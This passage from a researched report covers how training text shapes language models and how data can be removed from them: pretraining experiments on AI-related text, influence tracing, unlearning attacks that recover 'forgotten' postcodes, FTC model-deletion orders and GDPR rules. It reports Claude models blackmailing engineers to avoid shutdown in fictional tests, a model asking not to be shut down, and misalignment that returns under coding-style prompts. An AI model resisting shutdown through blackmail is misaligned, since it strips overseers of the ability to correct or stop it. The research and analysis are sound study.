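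The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action. The figures after post-training are for the 2,671 questions, with the models instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless. The last column is the average score on seven ability tests. All figures are percentages.

| Text about AI | Before post-training | Before, reserved questions | After post-training | Ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
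| Unchanged | 45 | 40 | 34 | 49 |
| Mostly removed | 31 | 22 | 28 | 48 |
| Bad examples added throughout | 51 | 40 | 21 | 46 |
| Bad examples added at the end | 74 | 68 | 43 | 49 |
| Good examples added throughout | 9 | 6 | 9 | 45 |
| Good examples added at the end | 1 | 1 | 9 | 47 |

The first two rows are the most relevant to reused text, because the researchers wrote none of the text involved. Removing ordinary discussion of AI cut misaligned choices from 45% to 31%. After post-training, the gap narrowed to between 4 and 10 percentage points, depending on the instruction. The blocklist also removed neutral writing about AI, so the comparison does not show that frightening stories caused the difference.

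Adding good examples had a much larger effect than removing text, and the effect extended to the reserved questions. Part of the benefit may come from how closely the documents resembled the test. Fiction with admirable AI characters, including a version of *Huckleberry Finn* with a loyal AI companion, helped far less.

Surprisingly, after post-training, the model trained on bad examples throughout behaved better than the standard one. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure made the bad behaviour easier to correct, as Li and colleagues had found with toxic posts from 4chan. Bad examples at the end made behaviour worse, and post-training did not undo this. Ordinary novels and forum posts are usually spread through pretraining, so their effect may be closer to that of the bad examples used throughout, which were less harmful.

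Good examples lowered the average ability score by two to four points. The model given them throughout training fell from 85% to 74% on easy school science questions but followed instructions as well as the standard model. The researchers could afford to train each version only once, at about $35,000, so some of these differences may be chance. Their models were also small, answered only two-option questions, and had none of the reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) that large developers use.

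Anthropic has reported a similar effect in much larger models. In fictional test scenarios, some Claude models blackmailed engineers to avoid being shut down, and Claude Opus 4 did so in up to 96% of runs. The company attributed this behaviour to "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation" (Euronews, 2026).

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) gives a fuller account, which puts at least as much weight on a gap in post-training. At the time, nearly all of Claude's safety training examples were ordinary chats, and none showed it using tools to act on its own. Kutasov and colleagues think that in the blackmail test, the model treated the prompt as the start of a dramatic story and fell back on what it had learned about AIs in pretraining. In a related test, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than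 Claude.

To test this explanation, they trained a model on 14 million tokens of new stories about AIs that behaved well. Misaligned behaviour fell significantly, although the stories were not about blackmail. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, a shorter version of the post, reports that a larger set of stories and documents about Claude's principles cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. These results show that stories can change how a model acts, but they are weaker evidence that old science fiction caused the blackmail, because the training could have reduced it whatever the cause.

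### Tracing an answer to its sources

Retraining a model without certain documents is the most direct way to find out what they did, but it is far too expensive to repeat for every forum thread. Influence functions estimate the result from a model that already exists. For an answer *y* and a training document *d*, the estimate is

influence of *d* on *y* ≈ ∇log *p*(*y*)ᵀ *H*⁻¹ ∇log *p*(*d*)

Here ∇log *p*(*d*) is the change to the weights that would most quickly make the document more probable, and ∇log *p*(*y*) is the same for the answer. If the two changes point in similar directions, more training on the document would make the answer more likely. The matrix *H* describes how sharply the model's error on its training text rises as the weights move, so the formula gives less importance to changes that would raise that error sharply.

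In 2023 Roger Grosse and colleagues at Anthropic applied this method to models with up to 52 billion weights. One of their tests used an answer in which an AI assistant asked not to be shut down. For a model with 810 million weights, the most influential passages mostly shared phrases with the answer, such as "continue existing", while for the largest model the passages shared themes with it, including survival and AIs with humanlike emotions. This fits the idea that larger models learn from the themes of stories about AI as well as from their wording.

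The method has serious limits. *H* is far too large to calculate exactly for a language model, so the researchers approximated it. They searched only a sample of the training text because searching all of it would have taken about as much computation as pretraining. The models they studied had not yet been through post-training, unlike those the public uses. They also found that influence was usually spread over many passages, so a list of the top ten can make an answer look more dependent on a few sources than it is.

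Text-tracing tools are simpler and faster. OLMoTrace, which Jiacheng Liu and colleagues at the Allen Institute for AI released in 2025, takes an answer from one of the institute's Olmo models and searches the trillions of tokens in the model's training data for long word-for-word matches, which takes seconds. The tool could find the nurse's thread if the model repeated a sentence from it, but not if the model gave the same advice in other words. A match also doesn't prove that the model learned the sentence from that thread, since the same sentence may appear on many other sites.

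Both methods need access to the training text, and influence functions also need the model's weights. Outsiders can therefore use them on open models such as Olmo, but not on the commercial chatbots that most people use.

### How much survives post-training

Some evidence suggests that post-training overrides most of what a model learned from earlier training text. In Tice and colleagues' experiment, post-training removed most of the differences between the models on personality tests. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) found in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* that even a very small amount of post-training could reverse a model's choices.

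Researchers trained models on artificial documents about dispatchers who choose ships for trading runs. In one version, dispatchers followed a charter of fair rules even when this cost more. The researchers then fine-tuned the models on 8,192 examples in which the charter and the highest profit led to the same choice. When the two later conflicted, the largest model followed the charter 90% of the time. Replacing 164 of the examples with ones that favoured profit reduced this to 13%, although the model's training had included 190 million tokens about the charter.

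The altered model still endorsed the charter in conversation about as often as before. A model's conduct can therefore change while its stated opinions stay about the same, and a survey like Santurkar and colleagues' would not have detected the change.

The effects of earlier training can also persist through later training. In Tice and colleagues' models, good examples still made a large difference after post-training, and Anthropic found that models which behaved better at the start of reinforcement learning continued to behave better than the others. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) describes an attempt to repair a version of GPT-4o that had become misaligned after training on insecure code. After training on 10,000 examples of good behaviour, the model scored almost perfectly on the standard test. But when the researchers added an instruction that resembled the original coding tasks,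 it again gave misaligned answers to two of the eight questions.

These findings are mostly consistent with the idea that post-training determines how a model behaves in the situations it covers, while earlier reading influences behaviour in other situations. Baines and colleagues tested this with two charter rules that appeared in the documents but not in the fine-tuning. Their largest model followed those rules 53% of the time, compared with 19% for a model that had not read the documents, so reading them had an effect but did not make the model follow the rules reliably. Anthropic's experience with blackmail also fits this explanation, because the behaviour appeared in a kind of task that its safety training had left out.

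The gaps may shrink as developers spend more on post-training, and Anthropic asks whether longer post-training will make models depend less on the characters they learned in pretraining. But developers can't write an example for every situation, and old text probably has the most influence in situations nobody anticipated, which are also the hardest to test.

### Separating a service's purpose from its text

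None of these experiments isolates the effect of a service's original purpose. A patients' forum and an insurer's help page differ in purpose, but also in subjects, writers, length and moderation. The training texts for Talkie and its modern twin differ in period, subject matter and scanning errors. Workplace archives such as Spirit's also differ from other text in several of these ways, and there appear to be no published tests of what models learn from them.

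A better experiment would assign the purpose at random. Researchers could ask thousands of people the same questions about diabetes, telling some that they were helping a worried patient, others that they were winning customers for a clinic, and the rest that they were training a chatbot. They would then train copies of one model on equal amounts of each group's text, repeating the training several times for each group, and give every copy the same post-training. Because the writers were assigned at random, differences in the models' opinions or in how they treated a worried user would come from the purpose.

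Having people write the text for this experiment would be expensive but possible. Anthropic saw an effect from 14 million tokens of stories, or roughly ten million words. Matching that would take about 5,000 people per group, each writing 2,000 words. A cheaper version could train models on identical text and change only a label at the top that gave its purpose. Any difference between the models would then come from what they had learned about the purpose.

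Betley and colleagues' comparison is a small version of the labelling experiment. The same flawed code did not make the model broadly misaligned when the user's request gave an innocent reason for it, such as a security lesson. If labels worked as well in pretraining, a developer could label a thread about *2001* as a conversation between film fans. The provenance records that let people trace where their words went would then also help the model use those words properly.

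## Removing data and restricting models after training

Suppose the nurse learns that a developer trained a chatbot on the diabetes forum and asks the developer to remove the old thread. The developer can easily delete its copy, but removing the thread from the model is much harder. How much that matters depends on whether the model stored the nurse's words or only learned patterns that many threads share.

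### How much models memorise

A model has memorised a passage from its training data if someone can extract that passage from it. The usual test is to give the model the start of a passage and check whether it continues with the exact words that follow. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025) reports such a test on 200 books and 14 models whose weights anyone can download.

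The researchers divided each book into overlapping passages of 100 tokens, gave the model the first 50 tokens, and calculated the probability that it would produce the other 50 exactly. They did this by multiplying the probabilities the model gave to each correct token. Even a model that gave every correct token a 90% chance would reproduce the whole ending only about 0.5% of the time, since 0.9⁵⁰ ≈ 0.005. They therefore counted a passage as memorised if the probability was at least 0.1%. A score that high is very unlikely to be due to luck. When they tested a novel published after the models' training, nothing in it came close to 0.1% except the copyright notice and popular quotations.

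Most of the models had memorised little of most books. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorised about 0.6% of passages sampled from Books3, a collection of pirated books on which Meta trained it. But it had memorised far more of some books. About 91% of the first *Harry Potter* book was text that the model would reproduce at least once in a hundred attempts, and the researchers got a nearly perfect copy of the whole book by starting with its first few words. The figure was only 0.4% for *Sandman Slim* by Richard Kadrey, one of the authors who sued Meta. This is consistent with *Kadrey*, in which the experts could not get more than 50 words out of Llama from any of the plaintiffs' books.

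Repetition probably explains much of the difference, since fans and critics quote *Harry Potter* widely online. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2022) reported that memorisation rose steadily each time a model's size, the number of copies of a passage, or the length of the prompt was multiplied. The effect of size also held in other families of models, but the effect of repetition was less consistent.

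A model is therefore unlikely to memorise the nurse's question, which appeared on one forum. It is more likely to memorise an office worker's email signature, because the same name and phone number appear under thousands of messages. De-identification before training should remove most such details, but a model may memorise any that the software misses.

Tests for exact copies also underestimate the problem. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) gives an example of a passage that a model had no measured chance of reproducing exactly, but about an 86% chance of reproducing with at most five small edits. A near-copy can still reveal personal information, such as someone's address.

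### Deleting the data and retraining the model

If a developer deletes the thread from its corpus, the model's weights do not change. The deletion is still worth doing because it keeps the thread out of the next model and any copy of the corpus the developer might sell.

Retraining a model from scratch without a forum thread removes the thread's influence completely, provided that the developer finds every copy. Otherwise, the thread could return through a website that quoted it or training examples written by the old model. The main obstacle is cost. According to *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* (Diamant, Glazer and Fetaya, 2026), a single training run for a large model can cost hundreds of millions of dollars. No developer would spend that much to remove one thread.

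A developer can instead collect requests and apply them all when it trains its next model, as Meta told the Cologne court it would. This costs little and works fairly well for a chatbot that the developer replaces every few months. It does not help once people have downloaded a model's weights, because they can keep using the old version.

### Unlearning by gradient ascent

Unlearning methods try to remove the influence of particular data without retraining the whole model. One of the simplest, gradient ascent, runs ordinary training backwards, making the correct next token less likely in the texts that the model should forget. If the developer did only this, the model would soon produce nonsense on every subject, so a common version also penalises changes to the model's predictions on a sample of other texts. The program then tries to increase

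(average error on texts to forget) − *λ* × (average change in predictions on texts to keep)

where *λ* determines how strongly the developer protects the model's other knowledge.

In *On the Recoverability of Private Information Unlearning in Large Language Models*, Hu, Tian and colleagues (2026) tested whether unlearning erases personal details. They invented 400 people, each with a year of birth, a blood type, a Canadian postcode and a nine-digit social insurance number. They trained two models, with about 7 and 8 billion weights, until the models had memorised every detail, then used five unlearning methods to try to remove some of them.

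After gradient ascent with the penalty, one of the models answered questions about the chosen postcodes with nonsense, and appeared to have forgotten them all. But the researchers recovered about 97% of them by choosing, at each position, the letter or digit to which the model gave the lowest probability, out of those that could appear there.

The trick works because gradient ascent makes the correct answer unusually unlikely. Suppose the next character must be a digit. A model that has never seen the postcode might give each of the ten digits a probability of about 10%. After gradient ascent, the model might give nine digits about 11% each and the correct one almost nothing, so anyone who can see the probabilities can identify the correct digit. When the researchers tried the trick on a model they had trained without the postcodes, it did no better than guessing.

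Another method, preference optimisation, trains the model to answer "I don't know". The researchers got around this by restricting the output to valid characters and choosing the most likely ones. The table shows how much the model seemed to have forgotten before and after they did this, where 0% means perfect recall.

| Detail to forget | Forgetting score, ordinary answers | Forgetting score, valid characters only |
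|---|---|---|
| Year of birth | 82% | 3% |
| Social insurance number | 53% | 33% |
| Blood type | 85% | 10% |
| Postcode | 47% | 13% |

A third method, negative preference optimisation, resisted these simple attacks better, but a wider search still came closer to the true postcodes than random guessing did. Hu and colleagues also found that the settings which hid information best often damaged the model's other abilities.

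The models had only five people's postcodes to forget, and they had memorised the details far more thoroughly than a chatbot would memorise a passing mention. The attack also requires the model's probabilities, which anyone can get from an open-weight model but ordinary users of a commercial chatbot usually cannot. Even so, the experiment is strong evidence that a developer cannot prove data was erased by asking the model for it and getting no answer.

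### Damage to other knowledge

Unlearning a whole subject is harder than unlearning a postcode, because facts about a subject depend on one another. Diamant and colleagues used five methods to remove hazardous biology from Llama 3 8B, then tested it on 100 harmless questions about closely related topics. The original model had answered all of them correctly, but after unlearning it answered 26% to 48% correctly, depending on the method. Its score on a broad test of general knowledge fell much less with some methods, from 60% to 54% in the best case, so a developer who checked only the broad test could miss most of the damage.

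*ShadowBench* (2026) tested what models still know about a person or thing after they stop answering direct questions that name it. After unlearning, Qwen3-8B still scored 58% to 69% on a test of indirect associations, down from 100%. Llama 3 8B lost more of the associations, but its score on a basic sanity check also fell from 100% to about half or less. The developer of a medical chatbot would be rash to use such methods to remove what it learned from a patients' forum, since the chatbot might lose sound advice about insulin along with the members' stories.

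Changing the weights may not be enough, because many chatbots also search the web, keep notes on past conversations, or look things up in a company's files. A chatbot whose model no longer retained the nurse's thread could still find it with a web search. *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026), a review of the field, concludes that tests of the model alone do not establish that data has been removed from these other stores, or that later updates will not bring it back.

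### Filters on a model's answers

Developers can also leave the model unchanged and check its answers before users see them. A filter might block phone numbers or any answer that matches a passage on a list. Adding a filter takes little work, and a developer can do it the same day someone complains.

Filters leave the data in the model, so they protect people only while the developer controls access to the model. Anyone who downloads the weights can run the model without the filter. A filter that looks for exact matches will also miss a copy with a few words changed. To block a particular person's address, the developer has to keep some record of it. If a commercial chatbot reproduces one embarrassing passage about someone, a filter may still be the most useful remedy, because the alternative is often to wait months for a new model.

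### Everalbum and the order to delete its models

Regulators have sometimes ordered companies to destroy a model. The best-known American case involved Everalbum, a San Francisco company that ran a photo-storage app called Ever from 2015 to 2020. People used the app to free up space on their phones, and Everalbum used some of their photos to develop face recognition.

The change began in February 2017, when Everalbum introduced "Friends", a feature that grouped its app users' photos by the people in them. Everalbum switched on face recognition for everyone and gave them no way to turn it off. In May 2018 it started asking users in Texas, Illinois, Washington and the European Union for permission. According to the FTC, Everalbum then implied on a help page that it used face recognition only if a user had enabled it, which was untrue for most users elsewhere until April 2019. About a quarter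 of the users who eventually made a choice turned face recognition off.

Everalbum combined millions of faces from users' photos with public datasets to develop its own face recognition technology. The FTC alleged that it had used Ever photos this way four times. The technology from one of these efforts went into both the Ever app and Paravision, a business that sold face recognition to other companies. Chopra (2021), a statement by FTC commissioner Rohit Chopra, mentions clients in security and air travel. Everalbum had told some users that deactivating their accounts would permanently delete their photos, but it kept those photos until at least October 2019.

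The FTC announced a settlement with Everalbum in January 2021 and made it final that May. Under the FTC's *Agreement Containing Consent Order*, the company had 30 days to delete the photos and videos of people who had asked to deactivate their accounts. It had 90 days to delete face embeddings (the strings of numbers that software derives from a face), unless the user had expressly agreed to them, and to destroy any model or algorithm it had developed "in whole or in part" from users' faces. The company had to confirm each deletion in a sworn statement. Akin Gump's *FTC Requires Company to Delete Proprietary Algorithm as Penalty* notes that Everalbum did not have to pay anything unless it later broke the order.

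According to the World Privacy Forum's *FTC proposes precedent-setting face recognition settlement*, Chopra wrote that the order made Everalbum "forfeit the fruits of its deception" and called it an important correction because the FTC had previously let other violators keep such technology. This is the best argument for deleting models. If a company has to delete only the photos, it can keep the product it built with them and so benefit from breaking its promise.

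The FTC's order probably destroyed older models that Everalbum no longer needed, though how much the company lost is unclear. Everalbum, which renamed itself Paravision, confirmed the deletions in one sentence of its 2022 compliance report without listing the models. It also stated that it had not trained the technology it was selling on Ever users' data. It had released a replacement in September 2020, four months before the FTC announced the settlement, and a spokesperson said the order "reflects a change that has already taken place", according to Biometric Update's *FTC declares facial recognition surveillance tech dangerous, warns against federal privacy pre-emption*. The deletion clause did not mention copies that customers might already have had.

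The FTC has used the remedy several times since. In 2022 it ordered WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, to destroy algorithms built on data that its weight-loss app Kurbo had collected illegally from children. In 2023 it ordered Ring, Amazon's doorbell-camera company, to delete models it had derived from customers' videos. Later that year it required the pharmacy chain Rite Aid to delete face recognition photos and anything built from them, and to tell other companies that had received them to do the same. But the FTC does not always impose the remedy. OkCupid's 2026 settlement, for example, did not address the photos the company had given to Clarifai.

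None of these cases involved a large general-purpose language model. Applying the words "in whole or in part" to such a model would be drastic, because a few unlawfully collected threads among billions of pages could require deleting the whole model. Deletion is a much fairer remedy for a face recognition model that depends heavily on one set of photos.

### When a model counts as anonymous

European regulators can also order deletion, but they first have to consider whether the model still contains personal data. The EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) says that personal data may remain "absorbed" in a model's weights, even though the weights are only numbers. A model trained on personal data is therefore not always anonymous, and regulators have to examine each model separately.

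Under the opinion, a model is anonymous only if there is an insignificant likelihood that someone could extract personal data about the people in its training data, or that a user could obtain such data, on purpose or by accident, by asking it questions. The regulator must consider every means that the company or anyone else is reasonably likely to use, including how much money and time it would take. Some models clearly fail this test, such as one built to imitate a particular person's voice.

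Under this test, it matters how a developer releases a model. The postcode attack is a realistic threat if anyone can download the weights, but less so if users see only finished answers. A company also needs evidence to claim that its model is anonymous, such as records of how it limited the personal data in the corpus and how the model withstood attempts to extract that data. Given the results of Hu and colleagues, a claim should fail if it rests only on unlearning and a few questions the model didn't answer.

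The test is sensible, but it is hard to be certain that a model meets it. Cooper and colleagues' averages alone would have made Llama look almost free of memorised books, yet it had memorised nearly all of one book. A regulator who samples a model for personal data could similarly miss a few people whose data is badly exposed.

### What unlawful training means for later use

If a company broke the GDPR when it trained a model, the regulator can fine it, temporarily restrict its use of the data, or order it to erase part of the dataset. If partial erasure is not possible, the regulator can order the company to erase the whole dataset, the model, or both. The measure has to be proportionate, so the regulator considers how serious the breach was, how many people it affected, and whether the company could fix the problem another way, such as by retraining.

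A regulator may also have to decide whether anyone can keep using the model. Suppose the travel site unlawfully trains a chat model on its members' private messages. If the model retains personal data and the site launches it, the EDPB says the lawfulness of the launch must be assessed case by case. A site that relies on legitimate interest will find the launch harder to justify, because the regulator should consider the unlawful training when it weighs the site's interest against those of its members.

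If a hotel chain acquires the model instead, it has to make its own enquiries and should ask where the data came from and whether a court or regulator has found a breach. How thorough it must be depends on the risk to the people whose data the site used. If the chain buys the model after reading in the news that a regulator has fined the site, it could hardly claim that it did not know about the breach.

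The outcome is different if the site can show that it made the model anonymous before anyone used it. The GDPR then does not apply to the model's operation, so the unlawful training does not make that operation unlawful. The regulator can still act against the training, but unless it orders the site to erase the model, the site can keep what it gained. This is close to the result Chopra objected to in earlier American cases. It follows from a law that protects personal data, but it gives companies a reason to train a model unlawfully and anonymise it afterwards.

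### Attaching a purpose to the model

Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier's proposal is meant for cases where nobody can identify the people behind the data but the model can still harm others. In their example, an insurer acquires a hospital's model that predicts depression from speech. The insurer could build the model into a larger program for pricing risk, so that the prediction affects applicants' premiums without appearing in their files. The GDPR covers the insurer's analysis of a caller's voice, but it does not stop the hospital from handing over an anonymous model.

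Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier propose that a model may serve only the purposes for which its training data was collected, with a matching rule for datasets. Anyone who trains a model, even on anonymous data, would have to prove what the data was originally collected for and keep to that purpose. Without the dataset rule, an insurer could ask a hospital for anonymised recordings and train its own model. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier point out that UK Biobank, a large British collection of health data, has shared anonymised datasets with insurance companies.

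Under the proposal, the hospital would declare a purpose, such as medical care, before training. It would also have to assess how others might use the model, including in ways it did not intend. Since insurance scoring is an obvious and risky use, the hospital would register the model with a public authority, which would list it in a public database. The hospital would need the authority's permission to publish the weights. The authority could instead require hosted access, where outsiders send recordings to the hospital's server and receive only the results. The hospital could then let another clinic use the model to treat patients but would have to refuse the insurer.

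The rule would also have simplified the Everalbum case, in which the FTC relied on showing that the company had misled its users. If the law had limited models to the purpose for which their data was collected, Everalbum could not have sold face recognition built from stored family photos, whatever its help page said.

### The problem of general-purpose models

The rule, taken literally, would forbid nearly everything a general-purpose chatbot does. A lenient authority might avoid this by accepting "general assistance" as the chatbot's purpose, but that purpose would also cover the insurer's use.

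Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier do not fully answer this objection. They argue that their rule should also cover general-purpose and open-weight models, and expect exceptionally large models to need registration. But registering a model does not give it a purpose that an authority could enforce.

Their risk assessment suggests a more practical version, in which the developer of a general-purpose model registers forbidden uses instead of permitted ones. These could include predicting illnesses for insurers or screening job applicants for signs of depression. If customers could reach the model only through the developer's servers, the developer could look for forbidden uses and cut off customers who persisted. It would miss some, because a request to summarise a caller's mood does not reveal what the summary is for. If the weights were downloadable, nobody could check how the model was being used.

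General-purpose models also weaken the rule for specialised ones. An insurer that could not get the hospital's model might give a recording of the call to a commercial chatbot and ask whether the caller seemed depressed. The answer might be less accurate, but the insurer could still charge the applicant more because of it. A law that forbade insurers to use such predictions would cover both tools without requiring anyone to decide what a chatbot is for.

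The two approaches work best together. A ban on the use is hard to enforce alone because applicants rarely know why an insurer turned them down. Keeping the hospital's model away from insurers removes the most accurate tool before anyone can misuse it. Purpose limits are also fair to the patients, who gave their recordings to a hospital they trusted, for a reason it had explained. For a chatbot trained on much of the web, lawmakers would do better to restrict particular harmful uses than to look for a single purpose in its training data.
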